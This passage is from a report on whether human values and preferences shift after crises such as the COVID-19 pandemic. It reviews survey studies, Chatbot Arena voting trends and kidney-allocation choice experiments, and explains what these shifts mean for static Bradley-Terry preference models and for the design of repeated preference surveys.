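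*Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Korsunava, 2025) uses four surveys of the project's Russian panel from 2020 to 2022. Korsunava stresses that changes were short-lived and values generally stable. Conformity, stimulation and self-enhancement fell slightly at the beginning. By the end, self-transcendence and self-enhancement had declined and hedonism had risen, while conformity fluctuated throughout. The early fall in conformity contradicts the Polish result.

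*Shifts in Emancipative Values during Times of Crises*, by Korsunava, Sokolov and Welzel, examines a different set of values in the same Russian project: emancipative values, which concern freedom of choice and equal opportunities. The surveys measured them through opinions on divorce, abortion, homosexuality and gender equality. Among the 737 people who answered all three surveys between June 2020 and December 2021, average support for these values hardly changed, and only about 2 per cent changed considerably. The paper cites estimates of almost 1.3 million excess deaths in Russia by September 2023, so the stability was not due to a mild pandemic.

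This result is partly compatible with the Italian one, because a virus bears directly on safety and obedience to rules but gives people little reason to reconsider their view of divorce. The Russian panel also began in June 2020, after the first shock, and women, younger people and people with less education were more likely to drop out.

Health worries had similar links with values in Australia and Russia. In Russia, people with more health concerns gave more weight to conservation and less to openness to change. Financial trouble was linked to values less consistently, with higher conservation in Italy but lower tradition in Russia. In the Russian data, health experiences mattered less over time and economic problems mattered more. A developer could therefore record both health worries and loss of income alongside people's preferences, but should estimate the effect of income from new data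 rather than use the Italian result.

### What remained by 2022

Muschalla and Brähler (2024), in *Life values in different age groups before and after global health crisis*, compared representative samples of the German population from 2018 (2,412 people) and 2022 (2,499 people). Achievement and benevolence scored slightly lower in 2022, and hedonism and self-direction slightly higher. Once other factors were set aside, the survey year explained less than 0.4% of the variation in answers for every value (partial eta squared below 0.004), while age group explained up to 11% (0.110).

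With two samples of similar size, a partial eta squared of 0.004 corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. The Polish rise in security was only slightly above this German upper limit, at about 0.15 standard deviations, even though the Polish study reports a partial eta squared of 0.02, at least five times as large. The two partial eta squared values are not directly comparable because Bojanowska and her colleagues followed the same people over time. Their calculation leaves out the stable differences between individuals, so the same absolute change explains a larger share of the remaining variation.

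The German comparison is good evidence that the pandemic did not transform average values for long. It provides little evidence about 2020, when the importance people placed on security could have risen and fallen again, or about changes in individuals, since the two samples contained different people.

In *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024) surveyed a new group of students at a German university each January from 2019 to 2022, 1,328 in all. The students rated 12 values from 0 to 80 while working through a real career decision. The researchers subtracted each student's average rating from that student's ratings, so the scores show how important each value was relative to the others. Between January 2020 and the second lockdown in January 2021, the importance of family and partner fell by 4.9 points, or about a third of a standard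 deviation. By January 2022, it had recovered half of this loss.

Freedom and independence rose from 4.3 in January 2020 to 6.4 in 2021 and 7.0 in 2022, a total rise of about 0.2 standard deviations. This was the only significant change that had not begun to reverse by 2022. Some restrictions were still in force then, so it may have faded afterwards. Financial security did not change significantly. The students said their own finances had stayed the same but their social lives had become much worse, which may be why the changes concerned relationships and freedom rather than money.

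We should read these figures cautiously because values also changed between the two surveys before the pandemic. Family and partner rose by 1.8 points between January 2019 and January 2020, when nothing comparable to the pandemic had happened. Environment and nature rose by 3.1 points during the second lockdown, but it had already risen by 2.2 points the year before. Some of this change must come from surveying different students each year.

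The pattern was different in Senegal, where Tobita, Diagne and colleagues surveyed residents of Saint-Louis in 2018 and 2022 for *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025). Power and achievement became more important, while benevolence, universalism, hedonism and self-direction became less important. Average monthly household spending per person had fallen by about 20 per cent. Food prices had also jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the pandemic was only one possible cause.

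The survey measured power by asking whether it was important to be rich and own expensive things. People who have become poorer may well care more about money without wanting control over others. The result fits Schwartz's view that power becomes more important in hardship, but the European and Australian figures would have been a poor guide for a model meant for Saint-Louis.

### The effects of other life events

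A developer with no data on a new event might look for an average across many kinds of event. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies of education, emigration, war, economic upheaval and other changes, with no separate category for pandemics. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, more than twice the rise in security in Poland. The effect on conservation values was 0.79 for economic events and 0.94 for war and terrorism.

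These figures are too high to use for planning. The studies disagreed so much that Pop and David advise against relying on the overall average. The estimate for economic events comes from two samples and the one for war and terrorism from three. Those three probably include the Israeli teenagers and the Finnish students from the previous section, since both studies are in the reference list. Anyone who has already accounted for those studies would count them twice. The table also misprints the standard error for war as 5.847, which repeats another statistic in the same row. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.16.

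All the average effects that Pop and David report are positive, including those for conservation and openness to change, which are supposed to move in opposite directions. Pop and David did not predict a direction, and the pattern suggests that their figures describe how much values changed, whether up or down. If so, noise alone would produce a positive average. Two random samples of 50 people from the same population would differ by about 0.16 standard deviations on average, ignoring the sign.

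Their most useful result is the estimate of how much values changed in studies with no event. It ranged from 0.28 for self-enhancement to 0.46 for conservation, about as large as the average across all events. Measuring an event's effect therefore requires subtracting the change that would have happened anyway, and surveys from before the event are again valuable for this.

### Estimates for planning

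For a future pandemic in a country like Germany, a reasonable starting assumption is that average values will move by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in the first months and be within about 0.13 standard deviations of their earlier level after two or three years. The values of very worried people will probably change more. Young people's values may too, but they dropped out of most of the panels. The table gives the evidence for each group of values, with changes in standard deviations where the studies report enough to calculate them.

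| Values | First two months | Later | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Up about 0.15 in Poland; conservation as a whole up in Australia | Almost back to normal after four weeks in Poland; conservation still up after eight months in Australia | Fairly sure of an early rise, unsure how long it lasts |
| Conformity to rules | Up about 0.2 in Poland | Conformity went up and down in Russia until 2022 | Unsure |
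| Hedonism | Down 0.1 to 0.2 in Poland; also down in Australia | Still down in Australia in late 2020; slightly above its old level in Germany and up in Russia by 2022 | Fairly sure of an early fall that later reverses |
| Self-direction | Thought up 0.25 to 0.3 in Poland; openness to change as a whole down in Australia | Up in Australia in late 2020; by 2022, up about 0.2 among German students and less than 0.13 among German adults | Fairly sure of a small later rise in rich countries |
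| Benevolence and universalism | Most parts up 0.1 to 0.15 in Poland; no change in Australia | Down in Australia by late 2020 and in Russia by 2022 | Unsure; a later fall is more likely than a rise |
| Power and achievement | No change in Poland or Australia | Down in Russia; up in Senegal, where households were spending less | Unsure; may depend on whether people become poorer |

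## Where a static pairwise model goes wrong

The pandemic and the war in Ukraine changed average values little, but they changed some preferences a lot, such as Germans' views on sharing health data and Ukrainians' views on joining the European Union. A static preference model treats all answers as coming from one unchanging set of preferences, so it averages old answers with new ones and combines answers from circumstances in which people want different things. It also misses changes that affect both options equally and records choices without the reasons for them. These faults may matter little when a shift is small.

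### Pooling old and new answers

Suppose that 70 per cent of people choose the private phone system over contact tracing before an epidemic, and 35 per cent do so after it starts. A developer has 800 answers from before the epidemic and collects 200 more during it. The combined data contain 560 + 70 = 630 choices of privacy, or 63 per cent. With only two options, the Bradley-Terry score difference that best fits the data is the logarithm of the odds:

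ln(0.63 / 0.37) = +0.53.

The difference for people's current preferences is ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62. An AI system trained on the pooled data would favour privacy even though 65% of people now want tracing.

Collecting more answers corrects this slowly. If new answers make up a share w of the data, the pooled share choosing privacy is 0.70 − 0.35w, which drops below one half only when w exceeds 57 per cent. With 800 old answers, that takes 1,067 new ones, and even then the model predicts a near tie. It takes 4,800 new answers to bring the prediction within five points of the truth. At 200 answers a week, the model would predict the wrong majority for more than five weeks. A shift as short as the Finnish students' reaction to the attacks of 11 September could be over before a pooled model reflects it. The emergency answers would then stay in the data and pull predictions too far towards tracing.

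Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, adopted the static assumption deliberately. It first used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates ratings after every game, so recent games count for more. In late 2023 Arena announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the order of the comparisons makes no difference. Its reasons were that most of the language models did not change and that the new ratings were more stable. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the site still gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of when it took place.

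This reasoning covers the language models but not the people who vote. Arena had already considered a change in its users' prompts or voting habits as one possible explanation for a gap between two versions of GPT-4. It rated the March 2023 version at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which means the March version should win about 57 per cent of the time. The March version was no longer available on the site after the June update, so many of the votes for the two versions came from different periods. Arena then brought the March version back, and it was still doing well after about 1,000 new votes, which is evidence against a change in the voters.

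A developer who wants to give old answers less weight needs to know which ones are old. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that widely used datasets for training on human feedback lack the repeated questions and timing information needed to check whether people's answers are stable. Ignoring time can make predictions worse. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that, in three of four settings, models trained on participants' earlier answers became less accurate over time for some participants.

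### Changes that affect both options

Suppose privacy scores 2 and tracing scores 1, and people then learn that the police have been reading data from both phone systems. Both scores fall by 3, to −1 and −2. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores, which is still 1, so it still predicts that 73 per cent will choose privacy. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't show that most people no longer want either system. AI Engineer (2026) gives the example of a joke that is less bad than another but still not worth telling.

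The remedy is to let people reject both. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this an outside option and fix its score at zero. The probability of choosing option i is then

P(i) = exp(ri) / (1 + the sum of exp(r) over all the options offered).

Nine per cent of people reject both phone systems when the scores are 2 and 1, and 67 per cent do when the scores are −1 and −2. Privacy's share among those who choose a system is 73 per cent in both cases, so the new question adds information without changing the old comparison. An option's score now has a meaning by itself, as the logarithm of the ratio of how often people choose that option to how often they reject everything.

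This matters for systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a standard system selected more than twice as many unacceptable answers when it chose among 32 as when it generated only one. A version that used the outside option to withhold poor answers cut these failures by 70 per cent. If an event made people dissatisfied with every answer a system could give, a standard reward model would still pick the least bad one.

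Some developers collect this information and then discard it. Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its creators removed those cases before training. Removing some rejections to balance the data also causes errors. Dropping half of them raises every score by ln 2, or 0.69. In the police example, privacy would go from −1 to −0.31, so the public would appear to have forgiven much of what it had just learned.

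### Missing context

Suppose 80 per cent of people choose option A over option B in calm times and 20 per cent do so in an emergency. If half the answers come from each period, the pooled share is 50 per cent and the fitted difference between the options is zero, which looks like indifference. The true difference is +1.39 in calm times and −1.39 in an emergency, and the model's predicted share is wrong by 30 percentage points in both. A routine test on held-out answers with the same mixture may not reveal this error, because the model will predict that 50 per cent of people choose A, which matches the overall share in the test.

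Training only on recent answers would fix the phone example but not this one. A model trained only on emergency answers would be wrong by 60 points once the emergency ended. When circumstances recur, the old answers are still valid, and the model needs data on which circumstance each one describes.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's inputs. In one of their examples, people's preferences depend on the month but the model ignores the date. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

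The Borda count can put the less popular of two options first. Suppose the phone example has a third option, slow tracing, which everyone considers worse than ordinary tracing. Suppose also that 60 per cent of comparisons come from calm times and 40 per cent from an emergency. In calm times people rank privacy first, tracing second and slow tracing last. In an emergency they rank tracing first, slow tracing second and privacy last. Privacy wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. Tracing wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with privacy and all of its comparisons with slow tracing, so its average is 70 per cent. The fitted model therefore ranks tracing above privacy, although most people's answers favour privacy in direct comparisons of the two. If the developer had left out slow tracing, the model would have ranked privacy first.

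The model can also give too little weight to rare, high-stakes circumstances. Suppose calm times supply 80 per cent of the answers, and option A then scores 1 point more than B. In an emergency B scores 10 points more than A, because it saves lives. People choose A 73 per cent of the time in calm and almost never in an emergency, so 58 per cent of all answers favour A and the fitted model ranks it first. Yet B's true score, averaged over both circumstances, is 1.2 points higher. People already choose B almost every time in an emergency, so making it even more valuable there would barely raise its share of the answers.

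Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which instruction each rater had followed. The method detected that the scores depended on something missing from the data. A developer can learn from such a result that context matters, but not which context. A wide range of scores for contact tracing could come from answers given at different times, or from two groups who have always disagreed.

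### Missing reasons

If people start choosing answers that favour contact tracing, pairwise comparisons cannot show whether their values have changed or only their beliefs. Their choices may not reflect a judgement about values at all, because people also prefer answers that are clearer, more accurate or more useful.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which introduces the Re3Culture dataset, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined how often people cite values to explain their choices. They selected conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations between people and language models, and used a language model to sort the reasons users gave in their written feedback. Only 11.4 per cent of the feedback explicitly attributed the choice to agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness, 29.5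 per cent factual accuracy and 17.4 per cent fluency. Many users gave several reasons.

Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups by how far apart the two responses' values were. The share of feedback that mentioned values rose from 5.7 per cent for the closest pairs to 15.5 per cent in the next group, then fell to 13.9 per cent and, for the pairs furthest apart, 10.4 per cent.

The 11.4 per cent figure counts the reasons people wrote down, which may leave out their real ones. Someone who calls a response helpful may mean that it agrees with them. But if the figure is roughly right, even an event that reversed every choice explained by values would change the share choosing an option by at most 11 points, and these conversations covered unusually value-laden subjects. A change in values could therefore be hard to see in ordinary comparison data, and a change in the data is weak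 evidence that values have changed.

People can also agree for different reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared most about whether information was accurate and could be checked, while the one from China cared most about public safety and social order. If false rumours caused a riot, the participant from China would have a new reason to support strict rules, but the one from Singapore might see no reason to change. A model that recorded only their answers would treat the two participants as the same and could not predict that their views might diverge.

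Value questionnaires alone do not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore complete a 21-item version of Schwartz's survey and then rank the values behind their answers to specific questions. The survey predicted which of two values a person would rank higher in a specific situation about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also depended on the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and justice, but self-direction outweighed it by about three to one in questions about personal life choices. A developer who learned that the importance people placed on security had risen by 0.15 standard deviations would still know little about how they now wanted a particular question answered.

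Asking people to rank their reasons for each answer helps somewhat. A language model judged 95.3 per cent of participants' responses to be consistent with the values they had ranked. Swapping each person's top two values lowered the figure only to 84.5 per cent. The order therefore carries some information, but many answers fit either order.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged language models

The phone system examples are invented, but Chatbot Arena provides real evidence about how judgements of the same things change over time, because some of the language models on the site stayed fixed while hundreds of thousands of visitors judged them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of these fixed models. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and could pick either answer, declare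 a tie or say that both were bad.

Chen and colleagues estimated the trend with the equation

"both are bad" = α for each pair + β × months since May 2023 + error.

Each pair of language models has its own starting level α, so β measures how verdicts on the same pair changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between these periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

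The researchers then tested other explanations for the rise.

| Possible explanation | What Chen and colleagues did | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Adjusted for the content and length of prompts and conversations | 1.57 |
| People asked harder questions | Used only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Companies changed how they ran the models | Used only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
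| The website changed | Compared votes only within periods between page changes | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Harsher people joined | Compared the same voters over time | 1.90 |
| Harsher people joined | Compared the same voters on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every test. Newcomers also became harsher. With each later month of arrival, a person's first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as language models improved. On the rating scale, an average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only from 19.4 per cent at the start to 20.6 per cent at the end.

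The choice between two acceptable answers changed much less. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A pairwise model cannot detect this common shift, but the shift is also a good argument for using comparisons. They would have given a developer much the same ranking throughout, whereas asking only whether each answer was acceptable would have led the developer to conclude that unchanged models were getting worse.

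The ranking was less steady earlier. In the first months of the study, the stronger model's share fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Those early months had few votes and a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general, but the evidence for stable comparisons comes mainly from 2024.

Scores can also change while people's preferences between two models stay the same, because the scores depend on how a developer counts votes that reject both. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when calculating their ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of such votes falls from 64 to 50 per cent because more people reject both. Its share of wins, including half-wins, then falls from 60.7 to 58.3 per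 cent, and the fitted score difference shrinks from 0.43 to 0.34. The models appear to have become more similar, although people who pick a winner still choose the stronger one two-thirds of the time. Recording rejections as a separate outcome avoids this.

The study has limits. People who visit such a site are unusually interested in AI. The log identifies voters by network address, so one voter may be several people. It also contains no text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical prompts. The average quality of the models rose almost steadily over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over those months. A vote also doesn't show whether people demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its faults.

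The drift was gradual, and no war or pandemic caused it. There are also signs of shorter shifts. The standard error of the main estimate more than doubled when the researchers allowed for influences that affected all votes in the same week, such as news or a temporary change to the site.

### Using fixed items to measure a shift

Because the rise was similar across language models, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some and remove it from others. They took the 18 fixed models that received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how harsh voters were each month using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that month's figure from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to get significantly worse; afterwards, three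 still did and one appeared to get better.

Re-anchoring uses people's ratings of unchanged answers to measure how far their standards have shifted. Suppose people reject a set of unchanged answers 15 per cent of the time in March and 21 per cent in June, while rejections of a company's product rise from 10 to 17 per cent. Stricter judges account for 6 of the 7 points, and the product may account for the other 1. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping fixed items in every round and asking both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Saved pairs of prompts and answers would be better anchors than fixed language models, because the models still receive new prompts.

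A developer who wants to follow people through a crisis can use the same method to measure how their preferences shift. The change on the fixed items is that shift, so subtracting it from the data would leave the system with outdated standards. Chen and colleagues similarly advise reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one.

Re-anchoring also works only for changes that the items share. If an epidemic makes people value tracing more and privacy less, that change will not show up in how they judge recipes or computer code. The fixed set needs to include questions that the event might affect, such as the choice between the two phone systems.

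### When a static model is good enough

Suppose an event reduces the share who choose privacy from 70 to 65 per cent, rather than to 35. The score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.62, but most people still choose privacy, so a system that has to offer everyone the same option should still offer privacy. The static model's forecast of 70 per cent is 5 percentage points too high.

Replacing the old data may not improve that forecast. An estimate from 100 new answers alone has a typical error of 4.8 percentage points. Pooling them with 800 old answers gives a typical error of 4.7, because the larger sample makes up for the outdated answers. In the original example, where the share fell to 35 per cent, the same pooling would give an error of about 31 points. Even if a developer knew the old share exactly, they would need nearly 700 new answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller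 shift as a statistically significant difference.

Most changes in average values during the pandemic were probably too small to have a larger effect than this. The Polish rise in security of 0.15 standard deviations would move a choice from 70 to 65 per cent only if a full standard deviation changed the score by about 1.5 points. A change of 1.5 points would turn an even split into 82 to 18, which is a very strong effect for a single value. Changes in beliefs and circumstances can be much larger, as with the rise in Ukrainian support for joining the European Union.

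A flawed model can be good enough for ranking options but unsuitable for predicting how many people will choose each one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same language model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores implied. Correcting for these similarities improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

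A shift of five points can reverse a majority, as when the share choosing privacy falls from 52 per cent to 47. When people are nearly unanimous, a small change in one comparison can also greatly alter what the model infers about another. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a model that infers how people would choose between A and B from data on A against C and C against B. Suppose 2 per cent choose C over B. If 98.01 per cent choose A over C, the model predicts an even split between A and B. If 99.99 per cent do, it predicts that almost everyone will choose A. The paper gives the last prediction as 0.96, but its own formula gives 0.995.

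Xu and Kankanhalli found similar jumps when they used DPO to train a language model on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The jumps did not always occur where the formula predicted. A developer who relies on a static model after an event should therefore ask people about the pairs that matter most, especially those whose scores the model inferred from nearly unanimous choices.

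## Asking the same people again and separating change from noise

When a developer repeats a question after an event, some of the people who answer differently would have done so anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues gave the same people the same moral choices several times in about a week, with no major event to react to. Depending on the choice, 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one. To find out what an event changed, a developer has to subtract this background rate, and should start measuring it before the event.

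### A panel or fresh samples

Unlike a panel, a repeated cross-section draws a new sample in each round, or wave, so it can't show who changed. Suppose the share choosing the private phone system over contact tracing falls from 70 to 65 per cent, because 10 per cent of people switch to tracing and 5 per cent switch the other way. Two new samples would show only the net fall of 5 points. A panel would show that 15 per cent of people had switched, and the developer could check whether they had fallen ill or lost income.

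A panel also needs fewer people, because comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes the lasting differences between people. A developer would need about 1,400 people in each of two fresh samples, or a panel of about 460, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in this example.

Fresh samples have an advantage because nobody in them has answered the questions before, and practice can change how people answer. Keswani and colleagues asked participants over several sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney, and those with the steadiest answers relied more and more on a single characteristic of the patients. Researchers using only a panel would record this as a change in preferences.

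A study can combine the two designs. In the last wave of their pandemic study, Welzel and colleagues added 381 new recruits in Germany and 461 in the United Kingdom to make the wave large enough to study smaller groups. A developer could also compare new recruits with panel members of the same age, sex and education. If their answers differ, practice or dropout has probably altered the panel. I expect that adding a small fresh sample to every wave of a panel would be worth the extra cost.

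### Ratings, best-worst choices or comparisons

Ratings can pick up small differences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four language models, rate each conversation from 0 to 100, and then rank the four models. They had trained one model on each participant's own earlier preferences and another on everyone's pooled preferences. The personalised model's ratings were about 1.5 points higher, but this difference did not show up in the rankings. Ratings can also show that people have come to like every option less. However, people may use the scale differently from one wave to the next, as they seem to have done in Poland, where most ratings of values rose during lockdown.

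Best-worst choices, which the Australian pandemic panel used, avoid this problem because they involve no scale. They are also efficient, since picking the best and worst of four items reveals the order of five of the six possible pairs. The drawback, as in Australia, is that an item's score can rise only if another's falls.

Pairwise comparisons share this drawback and collect less information per question, but they are easy to answer and match the data that developers use to train reward models. They are probably the best choice for updating such a model, as long as people can also reject both options. A short value questionnaire in the same wave would help explain any shift.

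Every wave should collect preferences in the same format. Participants in PRISM-X rated and ranked the same conversations in one sitting, yet the highest-rated conversation ranked first only 68.8 per cent of the time. A developer who used ratings before an event and rankings after it could mistake this mismatch for a large change in preferences.

### When to ask

Estimating the starting level and the drift in the first section's equation takes at least two waves before the event. Estimating the lasting shift, the temporary shift and the speed of fading takes at least three waves afterwards. Since nobody knows when the next event will come, the developer needs regular waves, perhaps every three months, and extra ones as soon as an event happens.

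Suppose an attack raises the importance of security by 0.20 standard deviations, of which 0.05 lasts and 0.15 fades with λ = 2.5 weeks. The rise would be about 0.15 after one week, 0.10 after three weeks, 0.06 after six and 0.05 after thirteen. If the next regular wave fell six weeks after the attack, researchers would measure a rise of 0.06 and miss the much larger earlier reaction, which extra waves after one and three weeks would show.

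The questionnaire should be ready in advance. Welzel and colleagues wrote new questions about the pandemic but skipped a full pilot test because events were moving so fast that their research might have become obsolete, and they warn users of the data about possible problems. A developer with a standing questionnaire could send it out within days and add a few questions about the event at the end, where they can't influence the earlier answers. Inviting a random half of the panel to each extra wave would limit fatigue.

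### Estimating how many preferences really changed

To measure noise, the developer can ask some questions twice in the same session, far enough apart that people are unlikely to remember their first answer. Preferences should hardly change in twenty minutes, so differences between the two answers are mostly noise.

Suppose 12 per cent of repeated answers differ within a session and 26 per cent differ between sessions held before and after an event. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives 14 per cent, which underestimates real change because errors also hide some of it. Someone whose preference has switched may pick the wrong option the second time and appear not to have changed.

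Let q be the share of preferences that really changed. People whose preference stayed the same give two different answers 12 per cent of the time. People whose preference changed give two different answers 88 per cent of the time, since an error in one of the two answers makes them match. Therefore

0.26 = (1 − q) × 0.12 + q × 0.88,

q = (0.26 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12) = 0.18.

About 18 per cent of preferences changed. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one answer does not make a mistake in the other more likely. It also assumes that errors are symmetric, so people who prefer privacy pick tracing by mistake as often as people who prefer tracing pick privacy.

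The estimate is sensitive to several things:

- **Memory.** If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the rate within a session understates the noise. With a true noise rate of 18 per cent, only 12.5 per cent of preferences changed.
- **Close calls.** Suppose half the questions are so easy that people never waver, and the other half have a noise rate of 24 per cent. The average is still 12 per cent. But if the event affected only the hard questions, 54 per cent of preferences on those questions changed, or 27 per cent overall. It is safer to make the calculation separately for easy and hard questions.
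- **Ordinary change.** Some preferences would have changed between the two sessions without any event. If 17 per cent of answers differed between two earlier sessions the same distance apart, using 17 per cent in place of 12 reduces the estimate to 14 per cent.
- **Sample size.** With 200 repeated answers of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 27 per cent. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 14 to 22 per cent.

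The result also does not show which way people switched. If 9 per cent switched to tracing and 9 per cent switched to privacy, the average would not change.

### The kidney studies

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 scenarios, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the repeated scenarios harder to recognise.

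When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three disputed scenarios in the second study, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six scenarios. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the disputed scenarios people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

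The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will answer less consistently when two options have similar scores, since the choice is then close to a coin toss. An event can also change the answers to these questions most easily. A change of 0.5 in the score difference moves an even split to 62 per cent, but moves a share of 95 per cent only to 97. A developer who dropped every unreliable question would therefore lose much of the evidence of a shift.

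Boerstler and colleagues also examined whether people decided the same way from session to session. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was only about 88 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to identify even a perfectly consistent rule.

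The researchers treat the gap between 80 and 88 per cent as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never made an error, and a real person with a fixed rule who wavers on close calls would also score below 88 per cent. Noise could therefore explain at least part of the gap.

Models of different people agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time, only about six points less than two models of the same person. Boerstler and colleagues find this surprising. But the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, and therefore up to ten times as many answers, which made them more precise. The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably larger than six points.

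### The larger follow-up

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with more people, recruiting 1,410 participants for five sessions up to three days apart. Each session again had 60 scenarios, and each patient was described by eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest two, four favoured each patient. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

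The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80 per cent. Average stability was between 80 and 94 per cent, depending on the scenario, which gives the figure of 6 to 20 per cent.

The noise correction uses the chance that two answers differ, so that figure has to be converted first. If a person gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time, two of her answers differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. The range of 6 to 20 per cent therefore corresponds to roughly 11 to 32 per cent, or somewhat less if a few people did most of the switching. Suppose no preferences have changed and 32 per cent of answers differ through noise alone. A developer who entered 20 per cent as the noise rate would wrongly conclude that a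 fifth of all preferences had changed.

Model stability measures how often the models fitted to two of a person's sessions agree, after allowing for chance. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive, but the coefficient is negative.) Random errors around a fixed rule would produce the same agreement after one day as after eight, so the decline suggests that some people's preferences changed a little.

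Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Models of different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with simple rules and relied more on the most important characteristic |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more complex rules, then simplified them in the same way |
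| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many characteristics throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many characteristics, with their relative importance shifting |

The evidence for shifting importance in the last group is weaker than it looks. The measure adds up the differences from each session to the next, so it can only grow, and it would grow even if people answered at random. The researchers say that people in this group may have answered more randomly. This group also decided faster than the people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable.

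Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model, which used a small neural network to produce scores, on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Much of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random departures from a person's usual choice.

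The growth of errors over time, mentioned in the previous section, is better evidence that the models became outdated. It was clearest in the least stable group, where the rise was statistically significant except for models trained on the second session, which narrowly missed significance. The increase was modest. For models trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies that the error rate in this group rose from about 27 per cent after ten further questions to about 31 per cent after 240. In the most stable group, it rose from about 15 to 17 per cent.

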